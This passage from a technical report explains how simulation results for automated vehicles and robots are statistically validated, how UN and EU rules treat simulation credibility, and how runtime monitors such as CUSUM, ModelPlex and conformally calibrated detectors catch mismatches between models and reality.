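Confidence intervals from control variates can also be too narrow when there are few pairs, because they rely on a variance estimated from those pairs. Badithela and colleagues checked this by treating one simulator setting as reality, so that they could compare the intervals with a known average. The control-variate intervals contained that average less often as the number of extra simulations grew. SureSim's intervals keep their stated confidence at any sample size. In the same experiment, SureSim's intervals were narrower than intervals from the stand-in real results alone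 at every confidence level tested, while the control-variate intervals were narrower only at lower confidence levels.

### Using simulators to place bets

Two 2026 papers from Iowa State University take an approach that requires no pairs. Chen and Weng (2026), in *Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Certificates*, criticise paired methods because exact pairs can be hard or impossible to set up. In their method, simulators affect only how quickly the physical results rule out wrong answers.

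Engineers can check the claim that a robot succeeds 90% of the time by imagining a gambler who bets against it before each physical test. The gambler starts with 1 unit of wealth. With one possible stake, each failure multiplies the wealth by 1.9 and each success multiplies it by 0.9. If the claim is true, the bet is fair, because 0.1 × 1.9 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 1. The chance that the wealth ever reaches 20 is then at most 1 in 20, or 5%. After five failures and two successes, the wealth is just over 20, so the engineers can reject the claim with 95% confidence. They check every possible success rate this way, and the rates they cannot reject form the confidence interval.

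The simulators' predictions determine how the gambler bets. If they predict a success rate of 60%, the gambler bets heavily against 90%. As physical results arrive, the method gives more weight to simulators that predicted them well. Inaccurate simulators lead to poor bets and a wide interval, but the interval keeps its stated confidence because only physical results change the gambler's wealth. Engineers can also check the interval after every test and stop when it is narrow enough, whereas stopping this way would invalidate an ordinary confidence interval.

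Chen and Weng report intervals 52% narrower on average than those of nine other methods, but only 10% narrower with ten or fewer physical results. That average excludes SureSim, which they could apply in only one experiment. Many of their "simulators" were probability distributions of scores, with no model of the robot.

An earlier paper, *Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Evaluation* (Mahboob, Chen and Weng, 2026), used bets to improve a single estimate of performance but did not provide a confidence interval. In a test with a real robot arm, most sets of simulators gave a better estimate of its placement error than a plain average of the physical results, but a deliberately biased set did not. The estimate's accuracy therefore depends on the simulators, while the intervals in the later paper remain valid even with bad ones.

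### Rare failures

SureSim and *Sim2Val* estimate averages, so they can miss rare catastrophes. Suppose the simulator leaves out a fault that makes a car crash once in 1,000 drives. A hundred randomly chosen pairs would contain no such crash 90% of the time. The correction would then be zero, leaving the simulated crash rate unchanged. An interval based on the spread of the paired results could also be far too narrow, because a hundred identical results have no spread. A 95% chance of seeing even one such crash would require about 3,000 pairs.

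The average closest distance from the intersection experiment has a similar weakness. One car might always stay 8 to 12 metres from other vehicles, while another averages 10 metres but occasionally hits one. *Sim2Val* acknowledges this and says validation must also measure extreme outcomes and target known kinds of failure.

*Coverage Aware Active Evaluation for Failure Discovery with Paired Systems* (2026) argues that methods for estimating an overall average are inefficient for finding rare failures. It proposes choosing each physical test by predicting where the real system is likely to fail, based on simulated results and a correction learned from earlier physical tests. The aim is to find many distinct failures with few physical tests.

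Tests chosen this way can't be used directly in a corrected average, because SureSim and *Sim2Val* both require cases sampled from the conditions in which the system will operate. Suppose a simulator is accurate by day but scores a policy 0.20 too high at night, and 10% of the real driving is at night. The right correction is −0.02. If engineers run half their paired tests at night because they expect more problems then, the formula gives −0.10.

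A team that oversamples night tests can correct its average by giving those tests less weight, as long as it knows how much it oversampled them. With hand-picked cases, such as the seven that Fremont and colleagues took to the track, nobody knows the right weights. A team that wants both a reliable average and a good chance of finding rare failures therefore usually needs two sets of physical tests, one random and one targeted.

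### When the software changes

A correction applies to only one version of the policy. Suppose the simulator accurately predicts a robot's grasps when its software moves it slowly. If a new version moves faster, an error in the simulated friction that hardly mattered before may affect whether objects slip. The old pairs would not show this, so the team needs new ones. Changing only the simulator takes less work, because the physical results remain valid and engineers can just rerun the simulated half of each pair.

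*X4Val* (Luo, Watson and colleagues, 2026), the successor to *Sim2Val*, reduces the number of fresh tests needed by reusing results from earlier versions of the policy. It trains a neural network to predict a policy's score from a description of the situation and any readily available measurements. This prediction replaces the simulated score in the estimate, so exact pairs are no longer necessary. Fresh tests of the current version are used to correct the network's average error. To avoid measuring that error on a network's own training data, the method splits the fresh tests into groups and measures the error in each group using a network trained on the others.

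The method was tested on six successive versions of a driving policy, using 1,000 results from each of the five older versions and 200 from the newest. The variance was 38.4% lower than with the 200 new results alone, a reduction that would otherwise have required about 325 new results. However, the experiment used a closed-loop simulator in place of real roads, so it doesn't show how much physical testing the method would save.

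Luo and colleagues also tested a real robot arm that stacked blocks. They could not measure the blocks' precise positions, so they could not create exact pairs. Instead, they trained the network to predict success from a photograph of the starting arrangement, using 5,000 simulated attempts by a different policy and 100 physical attempts by the policy under test. The variance fell in every configuration they tried, which suggests that some arrangements are difficult both in simulation and in reality.

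*X4Val* still needs fresh tests of the system's current version, sampled from the conditions in which the system will operate. It estimates only an average, and Luo and colleagues leave the risk of extreme outcomes to future work. A repair also changes the system, and a later section covers how many physical runs it takes to check a repair.

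## What regulators require before simulation counts as evidence

The methods in the previous section help a developer estimate how well its policy performs. A regulator has more reason to be sceptical, because the developer chose the simulator and the tests and benefits from a good result. Regulators therefore ask for a credibility assessment before they accept simulated tests as evidence. This is a documented judgement of whether a simulation is accurate enough for a stated use. The assessment has to state the use because the same simulator may be good enough for testing lane keeping on dry roads but useless for testing emergency braking on ice.

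### Credibility assessment step by step

Suppose a manufacturer wants to use simulation to show that its car stops in time for a stationary obstacle.

1. State the intended use. Here it might be braking from up to 15 metres per second on dry asphalt. The manufacturer also considers what a wrong answer would cost. A simulation that replaces a track test needs stronger support than one that only helps choose which tests to run on the track.
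2. Document the models and their limits. The manufacturer lists the tyre, brake and sensor models, where each parameter came from, and what the models leave out, such as brakes that fade as they heat up.
3. Verify the code. Verification asks whether the program solves its own equations correctly, which has nothing to do with whether the equations are right. Engineers can halve the time step and see whether the stopping distance changes, or compare it with the formula $v^2/(2\mu g)$.
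4. Validate against physical data. Engineers run paired tests and compare the results, using data that they did not use to fit the model.
5. Quantify the uncertainty in the simulated result.
6. Control versions. If someone updates the tyre model after validation, the old comparison no longer applies to the new simulator.
7. Restrict claims to the validated range. Suppose the simulator omits a brake delay of 0.05 seconds. At 10 metres per second, this shortens the stopping distance by half a metre, which engineers could easily miss. At 30 metres per second, the error is 1.5 metres.

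The fourth step is easy to get wrong. *Correlation of Software-in-the-Loop Simulation with Physical Testing for Autonomous Driving* (2024) describes how engineers validated a simulator that Volvo Cars uses for its safety functions. They ran scenarios on a test track, then adjusted the simulated scenarios to match the track runs, which is a reasonable way to remove staging errors. But if engineers also adjusted the tyre model until it reproduced those runs, they could not then use the same runs to validate it.

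For the fifth step, engineers can use a method from ASME, the American engineering society. Let $S$ be the simulated result and $D$ the measured one. Then

$$E = S - D, \qquad u_{\text{val}} = \sqrt{u_{\text{num}}^2 + u_{\text{input}}^2 + u_D^2},$$

where the three terms under the root are the uncertainties from the numerical method, the simulator's inputs and the physical measurement. If these are independent, the error due to the model itself lies between about $E - 2u_{\text{val}}$ and $E + 2u_{\text{val}}$ with 95% confidence.

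In the braking example from the first section, the simulated car stopped after 16.4 metres and the real one after 16.9, so $E$ is −0.5 metres. If the three uncertainties are 0.05, 0.3 and 0.2 metres, $u_{\text{val}}$ is 0.36 metres. The simulated stopping distance could therefore be as much as 1.2 metres too short or 0.2 metres too long. A simulated stop 20 centimetres short of the obstacle is too close to count as a pass, but one 3 metres short is convincing.

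The engineers should not accept the model just because zero lies inside that range. If the measurement were uncertain by 1 metre instead of 0.2, the range would run from −2.6 to +1.6 metres. Zero would then be farther inside the range, even though the engineers would know less about the model.

### Roots in engineering practice

These steps are older than driverless cars. ASME published a guide to verification and validation in solid mechanics in 2006, followed by standards for fluid flow and heat transfer and, in 2018, for medical devices. The medical standard requires more evidence when a wrong prediction would have worse consequences. NASA issued its standard for models and simulations, NASA-STD-7009, in 2008, after the loss of the space shuttle *Columbia*. During that flight, engineers assessed a foam strike with a model fitted to pieces of debris hundreds of times smaller than the foam.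 NASA's standard rates a simulation separately on several factors, including validation, the origin of its input data and the qualifications of the people who run it. For automated driving, *A Comprehensive Approach for the Validation of Virtual Testing Toolchains*, from the industry alliance IAMTS, describes a four-step method of comparing simulations with physical baselines.

### The UN rules of June 2026

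On 24 June 2026, the UN's vehicle standards forum, WP.29, adopted two parallel sets of rules for automated driving systems. There are two because countries check vehicles in different ways. In Europe and Japan, an authority approves a type of vehicle before anyone can sell it, while in the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles and the authority can investigate later. UN Regulation No. 185, under a 1958 agreement, is for countries that require approval before sale. Global Technical Regulation (GTR) No. 26, under a 1998 agreement, is open to both kinds of country. The drafters aimed for the same technical requirements in each set of rules.

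Both require a manufacturer to run a safety management system, meaning audited company procedures that cover the vehicle from design to retirement. The manufacturer must also write a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the system is safe enough in the conditions it was designed for. The evidence combines simulation, track tests and road tests. The standard is driving at least as safely as a competent and careful human.

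Manufacturers must show that their test environments, including virtual tools, meet credibility criteria, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*. Physical tests need this scrutiny too. In Fremont and colleagues' track tests, for example, someone triggered the pedestrian dummy by hand, which limited what they could conclude from the results.

An amendment proposed in June 2026 made the duty more specific for simulation. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), part of an online index of vehicle-regulation documents, it requires manufacturers to document the scope of each simulation toolchain (the simulator with its models and supporting software) and identify its limitations. WP.29 included this proposal in the version it adopted.

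An outside reviewer then examines the safety case. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) explains that this reviewer is the approval authority under Regulation No. 185 and an assessor designated by the country under the GTR. The reviewer can also call for confirmatory tests, choosing scenarios with the manufacturer's safety claims in mind.

Some of those confirmatory tests may be virtual. According to a European Commission note from April 2026, which GlobalAutoRegs summarises, they should stay within the toolchain's scope and capability. Virtual tests save track time, but the assessor still needs some physical tests to detect false confidence in the simulation, preferably tests that the manufacturer did not choose.

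### When a physical test contradicts a simulated one

The official summaries of the UN rules include no numerical tolerance for disagreements between simulated and track tests, and no rule about which result prevails if, for example, the car stops in simulation but hits the dummy on the track. Summaries can leave out details, but a fixed tolerance would be at odds with the drafters' approach. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026), Japan's representative, a co-chair of the drafting group, told WP.29 in March 2026 that the rules rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring after release than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria.

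The outcome therefore seems to depend on the reviewer's judgement. If the contradiction falls within the scope the manufacturer documented for its toolchain, either the scope is too wide or one of the two tests is faulty, and the manufacturer has to address the contradiction in the safety case. The law firm Sidley Austin notes in *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) that under the draft GTR, authorities could require demonstrations, audits or additional testing to substantiate a claim.

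WP.29's experts have also written a guidance document on simulation credibility and confirmatory testing. A version dated 13 November 2026 was prepared for that month's session. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the draft was meant to explain the rules without adding obligations, so any accuracy figure in it would be advice.

The EU's rules for fully automated vehicles, Commission Regulation 2022/1426, are more explicit about who sets the threshold. Under the 2022 wording, the manufacturer analyses its own simulator to determine how closely simulated and physical results must correlate. It must then show that the simulator meets that threshold and add safety margins that reflect the uncertainty in the results. The Commission's Joint Research Centre has published technical guidance on assessing virtual toolchains, and *Interpretation of EU Regulation 2022/1426* (Ciuffo, Reich and colleagues, 2025)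 adds guidance on testing for approval.

A simulator can meet a threshold of this kind and still give the wrong verdict. A manufacturer might reasonably require simulated stopping distances to be within 5% of measured ones, and the simulator in the braking example would meet it. The safety margin should prevent the error, because it would stop the manufacturer from counting such a narrow simulated pass.

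### Monitoring after release

The UN rules also require manufacturers to keep checking the system once it is on the road. Vehicles must carry a data recorder for automated driving. The American consumer organisation Consumer Reports (2026) describes three kinds of report in the draft GTR: prompt notification of critical occurrences, short-term reports on significant and critical events, and periodic reports on broader trends.

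These reports can test a simulation's predictions on a larger scale than any track can. For example, if the simulation predicts one emergency braking event per 1,000 miles, a fleet that drives 100,000 miles should record about 100, give or take 20. A count of 150 would be strong evidence that the simulated traffic doesn't represent real traffic, even if nobody had crashed.

That comparison needs the number of miles as well as the number of events. Consumer Reports makes this point about US crash reporting, and wants reports to state the miles driven under automation, whether the car was outside its intended conditions, whether a relevant system failed, and whether the car sought a minimal risk condition (a stable state, usually a stop). An engineer would need much of the same information to rebuild the event in simulation.

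Because crashes are rare, regulators are also interested in warning signs that appear more often. In October 2026, the European Commission presented a test of two such indicators on data from 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes, according to a summary by GlobalAutoRegs. Judged by distance to the vehicle ahead, a randomly chosen crash looked riskier than a randomly chosen stretch of normal driving about 88% of the time (an "area under the curve" of 0.883). For time to collision, the time until impact if neither vehicle changes speed, the figure was about 83% (0.832).

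These figures are encouraging for tracking trends, but any single warning is weak evidence of a crash. Suppose a threshold catches 80% of crashes and also flags 10% of normal driving. If one stretch in 100,000 contains a crash, only about one in 12,500 flagged stretches does. The data also came from human drivers. Automated cars may routinely keep different distances, so the indicators would need checking against automated fleets.

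### Where the rules apply

Under the formal notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, countries have six months to object to Regulation No. 185. If no more than a fifth of them do, the regulation takes effect at the end of that period, around 30 January 2027. Countries that object, or that give notice that they will not apply it yet, are not bound on that date. UN News had expected the new rules to enter into force in "roughly one month", and Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) repeated that estimate, but it was wrong for Regulation No. 185.

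On 24 June 2026, twelve parties voted to establish the GTR: Australia, Canada, China, the EU, Japan, South Korea, Nigeria, Norway, Russia, Türkiye, the UK and the United States. Albania, Azerbaijan and Tunisia abstained, according to the session report reproduced by GlobalAutoRegs. A vote in favour does not put the rules into national law. *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026), from the US road safety agency NHTSA, explains that each party is expected to start a process for adopting some or all of a GTR, and must give reasons in writing if it finds it can't.

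| Rules | Status in autumn 2026 | Who judges the simulation before release |
|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation No. 185 | Not yet in force | The approval authority |
| GTR No. 26 | Established, but needs national adoption | An assessor designated by the country |
| EU Regulation 2022/1426 | In force since 2022, most recently consolidated in March 2026 | The approval authority |
| US federal policy | Voluntary guidance under revision | The manufacturer |

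The EU is therefore ahead of the UN in requiring credibility assessment for driverless cars, but the UN already requires it for less advanced systems. UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), which covers systems that assist a driver who remains responsible, took effect in September 2024 and includes an annex on the credibility of virtual toolchains. China has told the UN working group that its national rules draw on the GTR and add more detailed provisions.

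In the United States, a developer can carry out the same credibility assessment as a European one, but no federal authority has to approve it before the car drives on public roads. The main checks come after release. NHTSA can investigate defects and requires companies to report certain crashes. In 2026 it sought to renew that reporting programme for three years in a streamlined form. On 31 July 2026 it also opened a consultation on new voluntary guidance, which may include chapters on safety cases and "advanced testing methodologies". Comments are due by 31 July 2027, though NHTSA may extend the deadline, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

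### Judging the process or fixing a threshold

Supporters of the UN approach argue that no single accuracy figure would suit every vehicle. An error of half a metre may be harmless for a truck driving 60 metres behind another but dangerous for a shuttle passing a cyclist. At the June session, the associations of carmakers and parts suppliers welcomed the safety-case approach, saying it combined a high level of safety with flexibility for innovation. They have an interest in flexible rules, but the argument against a single accuracy figure is sound.

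Consumer Reports argues that the approach needs firmer criteria, because comparing a car with a careful human driver is insufficient unless regulators specify how to measure the comparison. It also warns that without independent evaluation, a safety case could become a "documentation exercise" in which the manufacturer alone decides whether its car is safe enough. This criticism mainly concerns how the United States might use the GTR, since Regulation No. 185 already requires an authority to review the safety case.

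Even with independent review, two authorities could look at the same paired tests and disagree about whether the simulator is good enough. Under the 1958 agreement, countries that apply a regulation generally recognise one another's approvals, so a manufacturer could take its application to the more lenient authority.

The text of Regulation No. 185 may make consistency harder to achieve. A UK paper from September 2026 identifies requirements with no specific assessment provision, as well as assessment provisions with no corresponding requirement. It raises the options of aligning the assessment section with the rest of the text, simplifying it or removing it.

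A fixed threshold would make decisions more consistent, but the research that Lambertenghi and colleagues reviewed offers little evidence for choosing one. A fixed threshold might also lead manufacturers to tune their simulators to the official validation tests.

The same question has come up in talks about letting manufacturers replace physical tests with virtual ones in other UN regulations. The UK and the European Commission have proposed an approach modelled on Regulation No. 185, and the carmakers' association has proposed a "multi-layer" alternative. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a workshop left several issues open, including levels of credibility, the treatment of uncertainty and safety margins, and the qualifications authorities would need to judge a simulation.

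Japan has asked the UN group to consider whether systems that use one neural network for the whole driving task need their own requirements, because it is hard to see how such a network reaches a decision or to reproduce and explain a failure. With separate perception and planning software, an assessor can check whether a simulated pedestrian appears in the list of detected objects. A single network may not provide this list, so the assessor would have only the sensor images and the car's final behaviour to examine.

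Regulators could also let the required margin vary with the simulator, by requiring every simulated pass to clear the limit by more than the simulator's measured error and uncertainty. In the braking example, the simulated car would need to stop at least 1.2 metres before the obstacle. A more accurate simulator would need a smaller margin, so manufacturers would have a reason to improve their models and measurements. However, a manufacturer could understate the uncertainty or measure it only in easy conditions. An assessor could check for this by choosing some physical tests near the edge of the claimed range and seeing how often the results fall outside the stated margin.

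## Detecting a conflict while the system is running

Fleet reports can reveal an inaccurate simulation over weeks or months, but a car that has just driven onto a wet road has a second or two to notice that the road doesn't match the simulation. To do that, it needs a runtime monitor, which is software that checks during operation whether observations still agree with a model or a safety rule.

Without one, the failure may be silent. Or (2026), in *Silent Failures in Physical AI*, a review by the founder of the company STATE16, uses this term for a system that keeps acting with apparent confidence on a wrong picture of the world. Or gives the example of a warehouse robot moving at 1.2 metres per second. It takes 0.25 seconds to react, brakes at 1.6 m/s² and keeps a margin of 0.2 metres, so it needs

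$$1.2 \times 0.25 + \frac{1.2^2}{2 \times 1.6} + 0.2 = 0.95 \text{ metres}$$

to stop. Its map shows a clear aisle, but a pallet blocks the sensors' view, and the robot can rely on only 0.8 metres of free space. The instruction to fetch a pallet is harmless, and the motor controller accepts the speed command because it trusts the map. No software crashes, and the robot drives on.

Engineers use three main kinds of monitor to catch such problems.

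| | Residual test | ModelPlex monitor | Learned detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | A predicted value and a measured one | Successive measurements and the command between them | Camera images or other complex data |
| Computation | Divides the difference by the usual measurement error | Evaluates a formula derived from a proved model | Scores how unusual the data are |
| Output | An alarm if the difference is large or persistent | Compliance or violation | An alarm if the score exceeds a threshold |
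| Typical failure | Raises false alarms when the prediction omits something ordinary, such as a hill | Reports harmless departures from the model | Misses a conflict that looks ordinary |

### Comparing predictions with measurements

A residual is the difference between what a model predicted and what the system measured. Dividing it by $\sigma$, the standard deviation of the measurement error, shows whether it is larger than noise would explain. For braking, the useful quantity is the shortfall

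$$z_t = \frac{\hat{y}_t - y_t}{\sigma},$$

where $\hat{y}_t$ is the predicted deceleration at check $t$ and $y_t$ is the measured one.

In the earlier example, the car's simulator assumed a friction coefficient of 0.8 on a road where it was 0.4. The simulator predicts a deceleration of 7.8 m/s² under full braking, but the car measures 3.9 m/s². If $\sigma$ is 0.5 m/s², the shortfall is nearly eight standard deviations, far too large to be noise.

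Smaller changes are harder to detect because the monitor runs so often. Suppose engineers set the threshold at 2.3 standard deviations, which noise alone exceeds in 1% of checks. At ten checks a second, the monitor makes 36,000 checks an hour and raises 360 false alarms. A car that stopped for each one would be useless and a hazard to the traffic behind it.

Raising the threshold to 5.4 standard deviations cuts this to about one false alarm per 1,000 hours, but the monitor then misses moderate changes. If braking weakens from 7.8 to 6.8 m/s², the average shortfall is only two standard deviations. About one check in 3,300 would then exceed the threshold, so the car would have to brake hard for an average of five and a half minutes before the monitor raised an alarm.

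Monitors therefore accumulate evidence over time. A standard method is CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, which keeps a running total

$$C_t = \max(0,\; C_{t-1} + z_t - k)$$

and raises an alarm when $C_t$ exceeds a limit $h$. The allowance $k$ is usually half the change that engineers want to detect. When the model is right, the shortfalls average zero, so subtracting $k$ keeps pulling the total back towards zero. When braking is persistently weak, the total climbs.

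The next table uses made-up readings with $k = 1$ and $h = 8$. The road becomes slightly slippery just before check 4.

| Check | Shortfall, $z_t$ | Running total, $C_t$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | 0 |
| 2 | −0.8 | 0 |
| 3 | 1.1 | 0.1 |
| 4 | 2.4 | 1.5 |
| 5 | 1.6 | 2.1 |
| 6 | 2.9 | 4.0 |
| 7 | 1.2 | 4.2 |
| 8 | 2.7 | 5.9 |
| 9 | 2.1 | 7.0 |
| 10 | 3.0 | 9.0 (alarm) |

No single shortfall here comes near the simple threshold of 5.4, but the CUSUM total passes its limit 0.7 seconds after the change. A standard approximation gives an average delay of about nine checks for a change of this size, and roughly 1,200 hours between false alarms. A car can run the simple threshold test alongside CUSUM, since it is slightly faster at detecting a sudden large change. A shortfall of 7.8 exceeds 5.4 on the first check, while CUSUM adds 6.8 per check and needs two checks to pass its limit.

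These figures assume that measurement errors are independent from one check to the next. Persistent errors violate this assumption, and CUSUM is especially sensitive to them because it adds them up. On a 10% downhill slope, for example, gravity reduces the car's deceleration by about 1 m/s². If the model assumes a level road, this shortfall looks like the one in the table, and the monitor raises an alarm within about a second even though the tyres and road surface are fine.

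A residual test can also miss a large error in the model. Suppose the driver software brakes gently, at 2 m/s². The wet road can provide up to 3.9 m/s², so the car slows exactly as predicted and the residual is zero. The false friction value produces a residual only when the software requests more braking than the wet road can provide, which may be in an emergency. Monitoring ordinary driving therefore gives little evidence about braking at the limit.

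### Checking reality against a proved model

Detecting weak braking doesn't tell a robot whether it is still safe. To answer that, engineers need to know which conditions safety depends on, and for simple models they can prove them. Mitsch, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016), in *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots*, proved that a robot avoids stationary obstacles if it accelerates only when the distance to the nearest one exceeds

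$$\frac{v^2}{2b} + \Big(\frac{A}{b}+1\Big)\Big(\frac{A}{2}\varepsilon^2 + \varepsilon v\Big).$$

Here $v$ is its speed, $b$ its braking deceleration, $A$ its maximum acceleration and $\varepsilon$ the longest time between two decisions. The first term is the distance needed to stop. The second allows for accelerating until the next decision and then braking from the higher speed.

For a robot moving at 1 metre per second, with $A$ and $b$ both 1 m/s² and $\varepsilon$ of 0.05 seconds, the limit is about 0.60 metres. If the real brakes deliver only half the assumed deceleration, the same formula gives 1.15 metres. A robot 0.8 metres from a wall would then satisfy the rule it was built with and still be too close. Mitsch and colleagues point out that formal verification can prove that a model has no bugs but not that it is realistic.

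*ModelPlex* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2016) introduced a way to check for a conflict between a model and the real system during operation. It takes a model that engineers have already proved safe and derives a formula for comparing it with live measurements. If the formula holds, the verified model could have produced what the system just did, so the safety proof covers it.

1. Engineers write the controller and the physics as one program. The car is $p$ metres from the wall. In each cycle, the controller may choose any velocity $v$ for which $p + Tv > 0$, where $T$ is the longest cycle time and velocities towards the wall are negative. The car then moves at that velocity until the next cycle.
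2. They prove that every possible run of the program keeps the car in front of the wall. They do this with KeYmaera X, a theorem prover, which is software that checks each step of a mathematical proof.
3. They write down what it means for two measurements to be compatible with the model: some run of the program must lead from the first to the second.
4. The prover converts each part of the program into logic and arithmetic. For example, a choice between two actions becomes an "or", and a simple equation of motion becomes its solution.
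5. It removes the remaining unknowns. This leaves a formula that contains only quantities the car can measure or already knows.

*Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (2025) gives the resulting check on the controller:

$$p^+ = p \;\land\; p + Tv^+ > 0 \;\land\; t^+ = 0.$$

The plus sign marks values after the controller has acted, $\land$ means "and", and $t$ is a clock that restarts in each cycle. Suppose the car is 2 metres from the wall and $T$ is 0.5 seconds. A command to approach at 3 metres per second passes, since the car will still be half a metre away at the end of the cycle, but one at 5 metres per second fails. The check needs only the controller's output, so it works even if the controller is a neural network that nobody can interpret.

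This is a control monitor, which checks a decision. A model monitor also checks the physical result. If the model assumes that the car moves at exactly the commanded velocity, its formula includes

$$p^+ = p + v^+t^+ \;\land\; 0 \le t^+ \le T.$$

After half a second at 3 metres per second, the car should be 0.5 metres from the wall. If it is only 0.3 metres away, it moved faster than commanded, and the model monitor reports a violation even though the command was acceptable.

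A control monitor runs before a command reaches the motors, so the system can discard the command and substitute a safe one. A model monitor can detect a deviation only after it has happened, when it is too late to prevent it. Mitsch and Platzer note that if reality can differ from the model without limit, no response is guaranteed to work. Engineers therefore have to assume a maximum deviation and leave enough distance for it.

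A monitor violation doesn't necessarily mean danger. Platzer (2019), in *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems*, models a bouncing ball that loses no speed when it hits the ground, and proves that it never rises above its starting height. A real ball loses speed, so it violates the monitors derived from this model. If it falls from 1 metre, it hits the ground at 4.4 metres per second and might rebound at 3.5 instead of the predicted 4.4. But it rises to only about 0.6 metres, so the property Platzer proved still holds.

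Engineers could prevent this alarm by letting the modelled ball lose any fraction of its speed. Looser models produce fewer needless alarms, but they can make the system more cautious. A robot whose model allows for anything from full braking to half braking must always keep enough distance to stop with half braking.

The proofs take too long to carry out during operation, so engineers complete them beforehand and the machine only evaluates the finished formula. Evaluating it still needs care, because the formula assumes exact numbers and computers round them. Platzer describes VeriPhy, a tool that converts a verified model into machine code and produces a proof that the conversion preserves safety.

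### Sensor error and slow drift

An exact comparison would fail constantly on a real machine because every measurement is slightly off. *Verified Runtime Model Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2018) extended ModelPlex to sensors with error of at most a known limit $\Delta$. The monitor then accepts two readings if the model allows the system to move from a possible true value within $\Delta$ of the first reading to one within $\Delta$ of the second.

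In one example, an aircraft has to avoid another one flying at constant speed. If the sensor can be off by 0.1 in either direction, two readings of the same speed can differ by up to 0.2. A monitor that compares only consecutive readings therefore accepts any change up to that size, even if the changes continue in the same direction. After ten steps, the true speed could have drifted by 2.2 without a violation.

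To catch drift, the monitor has to remember which true speeds remain possible. Suppose it receives these four readings.

| Reading | Change from previous reading | True speeds that fit this reading | True speeds that fit all readings so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | | 0.35 to 0.55 | 0.35 to 0.55 |
| 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.45 to 0.65 | 0.45 to 0.55 |
| 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.50 to 0.70 | 0.50 to 0.55 |
| 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.60 to 0.80 | None |

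Every change is below 0.2, so the pairwise monitor reports nothing. The monitor with memory reports a violation at the fourth reading, because no constant speed fits all four. It needs to store only the upper and lower ends of the range in the last column, not the whole history.

Mitsch and Platzer tested their monitors in simulation with randomly injected disturbances. With perfect sensors, the monitors classified every step correctly. When they added sensor error to a model of a water tank, 94% of the steps the monitor accepted actually complied with the model. The remaining 6% were deviations too small to distinguish from sensor error.

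The method's guarantees depend on the limit $\Delta$. If the sensor breaks and reports values that are off by 0.5, the monitor may accept an unsafe situation or reject a safe one. Mitsch and Platzer assume that other software has already detected faulty sensors and corrected outlying readings, but that software can misidentify which readings are wrong.

### Learned detectors and conformal calibration

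For images and similar data, developers train a detector to score how unusual each observation is, because nobody can write a formula for how a street should look to a camera.

One kind of detector measures how much an image differs from those in the training set. It usually compares features, the numbers a neural network computes to summarise an image, because individual pixels change with every shadow. Another kind measures a world model's "surprise", the difference between its prediction and what the sensors then record. If a robot pushes a box and the box doesn't move as predicted, the surprise is high. Ma and colleagues cite AdaReP, a 2026 method that uses this kind of mismatch to adjust how a robot revises its plans.

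A surprise score of 14.2 means nothing by itself, so developers need a principled way to choose the threshold. Conformal calibration sets it from past runs in which nothing went wrong. If $s_{(1)} \le s_{(2)} \le \dots \le s_{(n)}$ are the scores of $n$ such runs in increasing order, and $\alpha$ is the acceptable false-alarm rate, the threshold is

$$q = s_{(m)}, \qquad m = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil,$$

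where the brackets mean rounding up. With 99 runs and a rate of 5%, $m$ is 95, so the threshold is the 95th lowest score.

If the next normal run comes from the same conditions as the 99 earlier ones, its score is equally likely to fall in any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. It exceeds the 95th lowest earlier score only if it falls in one of the top five places, which has a probability of 5%. This holds even if the scores don't follow a bell curve or the detector performs poorly.

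Developers can use the highest score in each run for this calculation. The 5% limit then applies to each run as a whole, however many checks it contains, which avoids hundreds of false alarms an hour. Lower limits require more data. A limit of one false alarm per 1,000 runs needs at least 999 calibration runs, because with fewer, the required score would be higher than any in the sample.

The guarantee is also an average over possible calibration sets. With 99 runs, the true false-alarm rate for a given threshold could plausibly be from 2% to 10%.

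More importantly, the guarantee doesn't cover missed conflicts. A detector that produced random numbers would also have a 5% false-alarm rate after calibration, but it would catch only 5% of real conflicts. To find out how many conflicts a detector catches, developers have to test it on runs where something went wrong. A good policy produces few such runs, and the next failure may look different from the ones they collected.

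The main assumption is exchangeability, which means the order of the runs carries no information, so the new run comes from the same conditions as the calibration runs. A detector calibrated in summer may raise constant alarms on snow, even if the car drives well on it. A worn camera or a software update can have the same effect. Calibrating in simulation carries the same risk, because real sensor noise may push every normal run over the threshold. Developers who want the stated false-alarm rate on a physical robot should calibrate on that robot and repeat the calibration when the system changes.

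Recent papers treat these scores as one part of a larger check. Ma and colleagues propose that a world model should pass its predictions and unresolved assumptions to a separate safety filter, which would accept, modify or reject each action. The filter would also check whether observations are recent and whether a backup action is available. This design is a research direction and has not been tested.

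Or's 2026 review covers eleven areas of research, including uncertainty estimation and safe control, and finds that none provides a complete check on a learned model's proposed action before the robot moves. The review also describes a conservative way to use a detector's output. The robot takes an action only if it is safe in every state the robot considers possible, and a warning from the detector widens the range of possible states. Suppose the warehouse robot needs 0.95 metres of free space and measures 1.1. If the uncertainty is 0.1 metres, it has at least 1.0 metre and may proceed. If a detector reports an unfamiliar image and the uncertainty grows to 0.3 metres, it can count on only 0.8 metres and must slow down or stop.

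### Detecting a conflict does not show which side is wrong

When the car measures 3.9 m/s² instead of 7.8, the residual is the same whether the road is wet, the brakes are worn or the sensor is faulty. The four aircraft readings could likewise mean that the sensor is drifting or that the other aircraft is speeding up. Mitsch and Platzer's method assumes that sensor error stays within its limit, so their monitor would attribute the change to the aircraft.

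The software on a lunar lander built by the Japanese company ispace for its HAKUTO-R programme relied on the opposite assumption. The lander attempted to land on 26 April 2023, Japanese time, and ispace (2023) published its analysis a month later.

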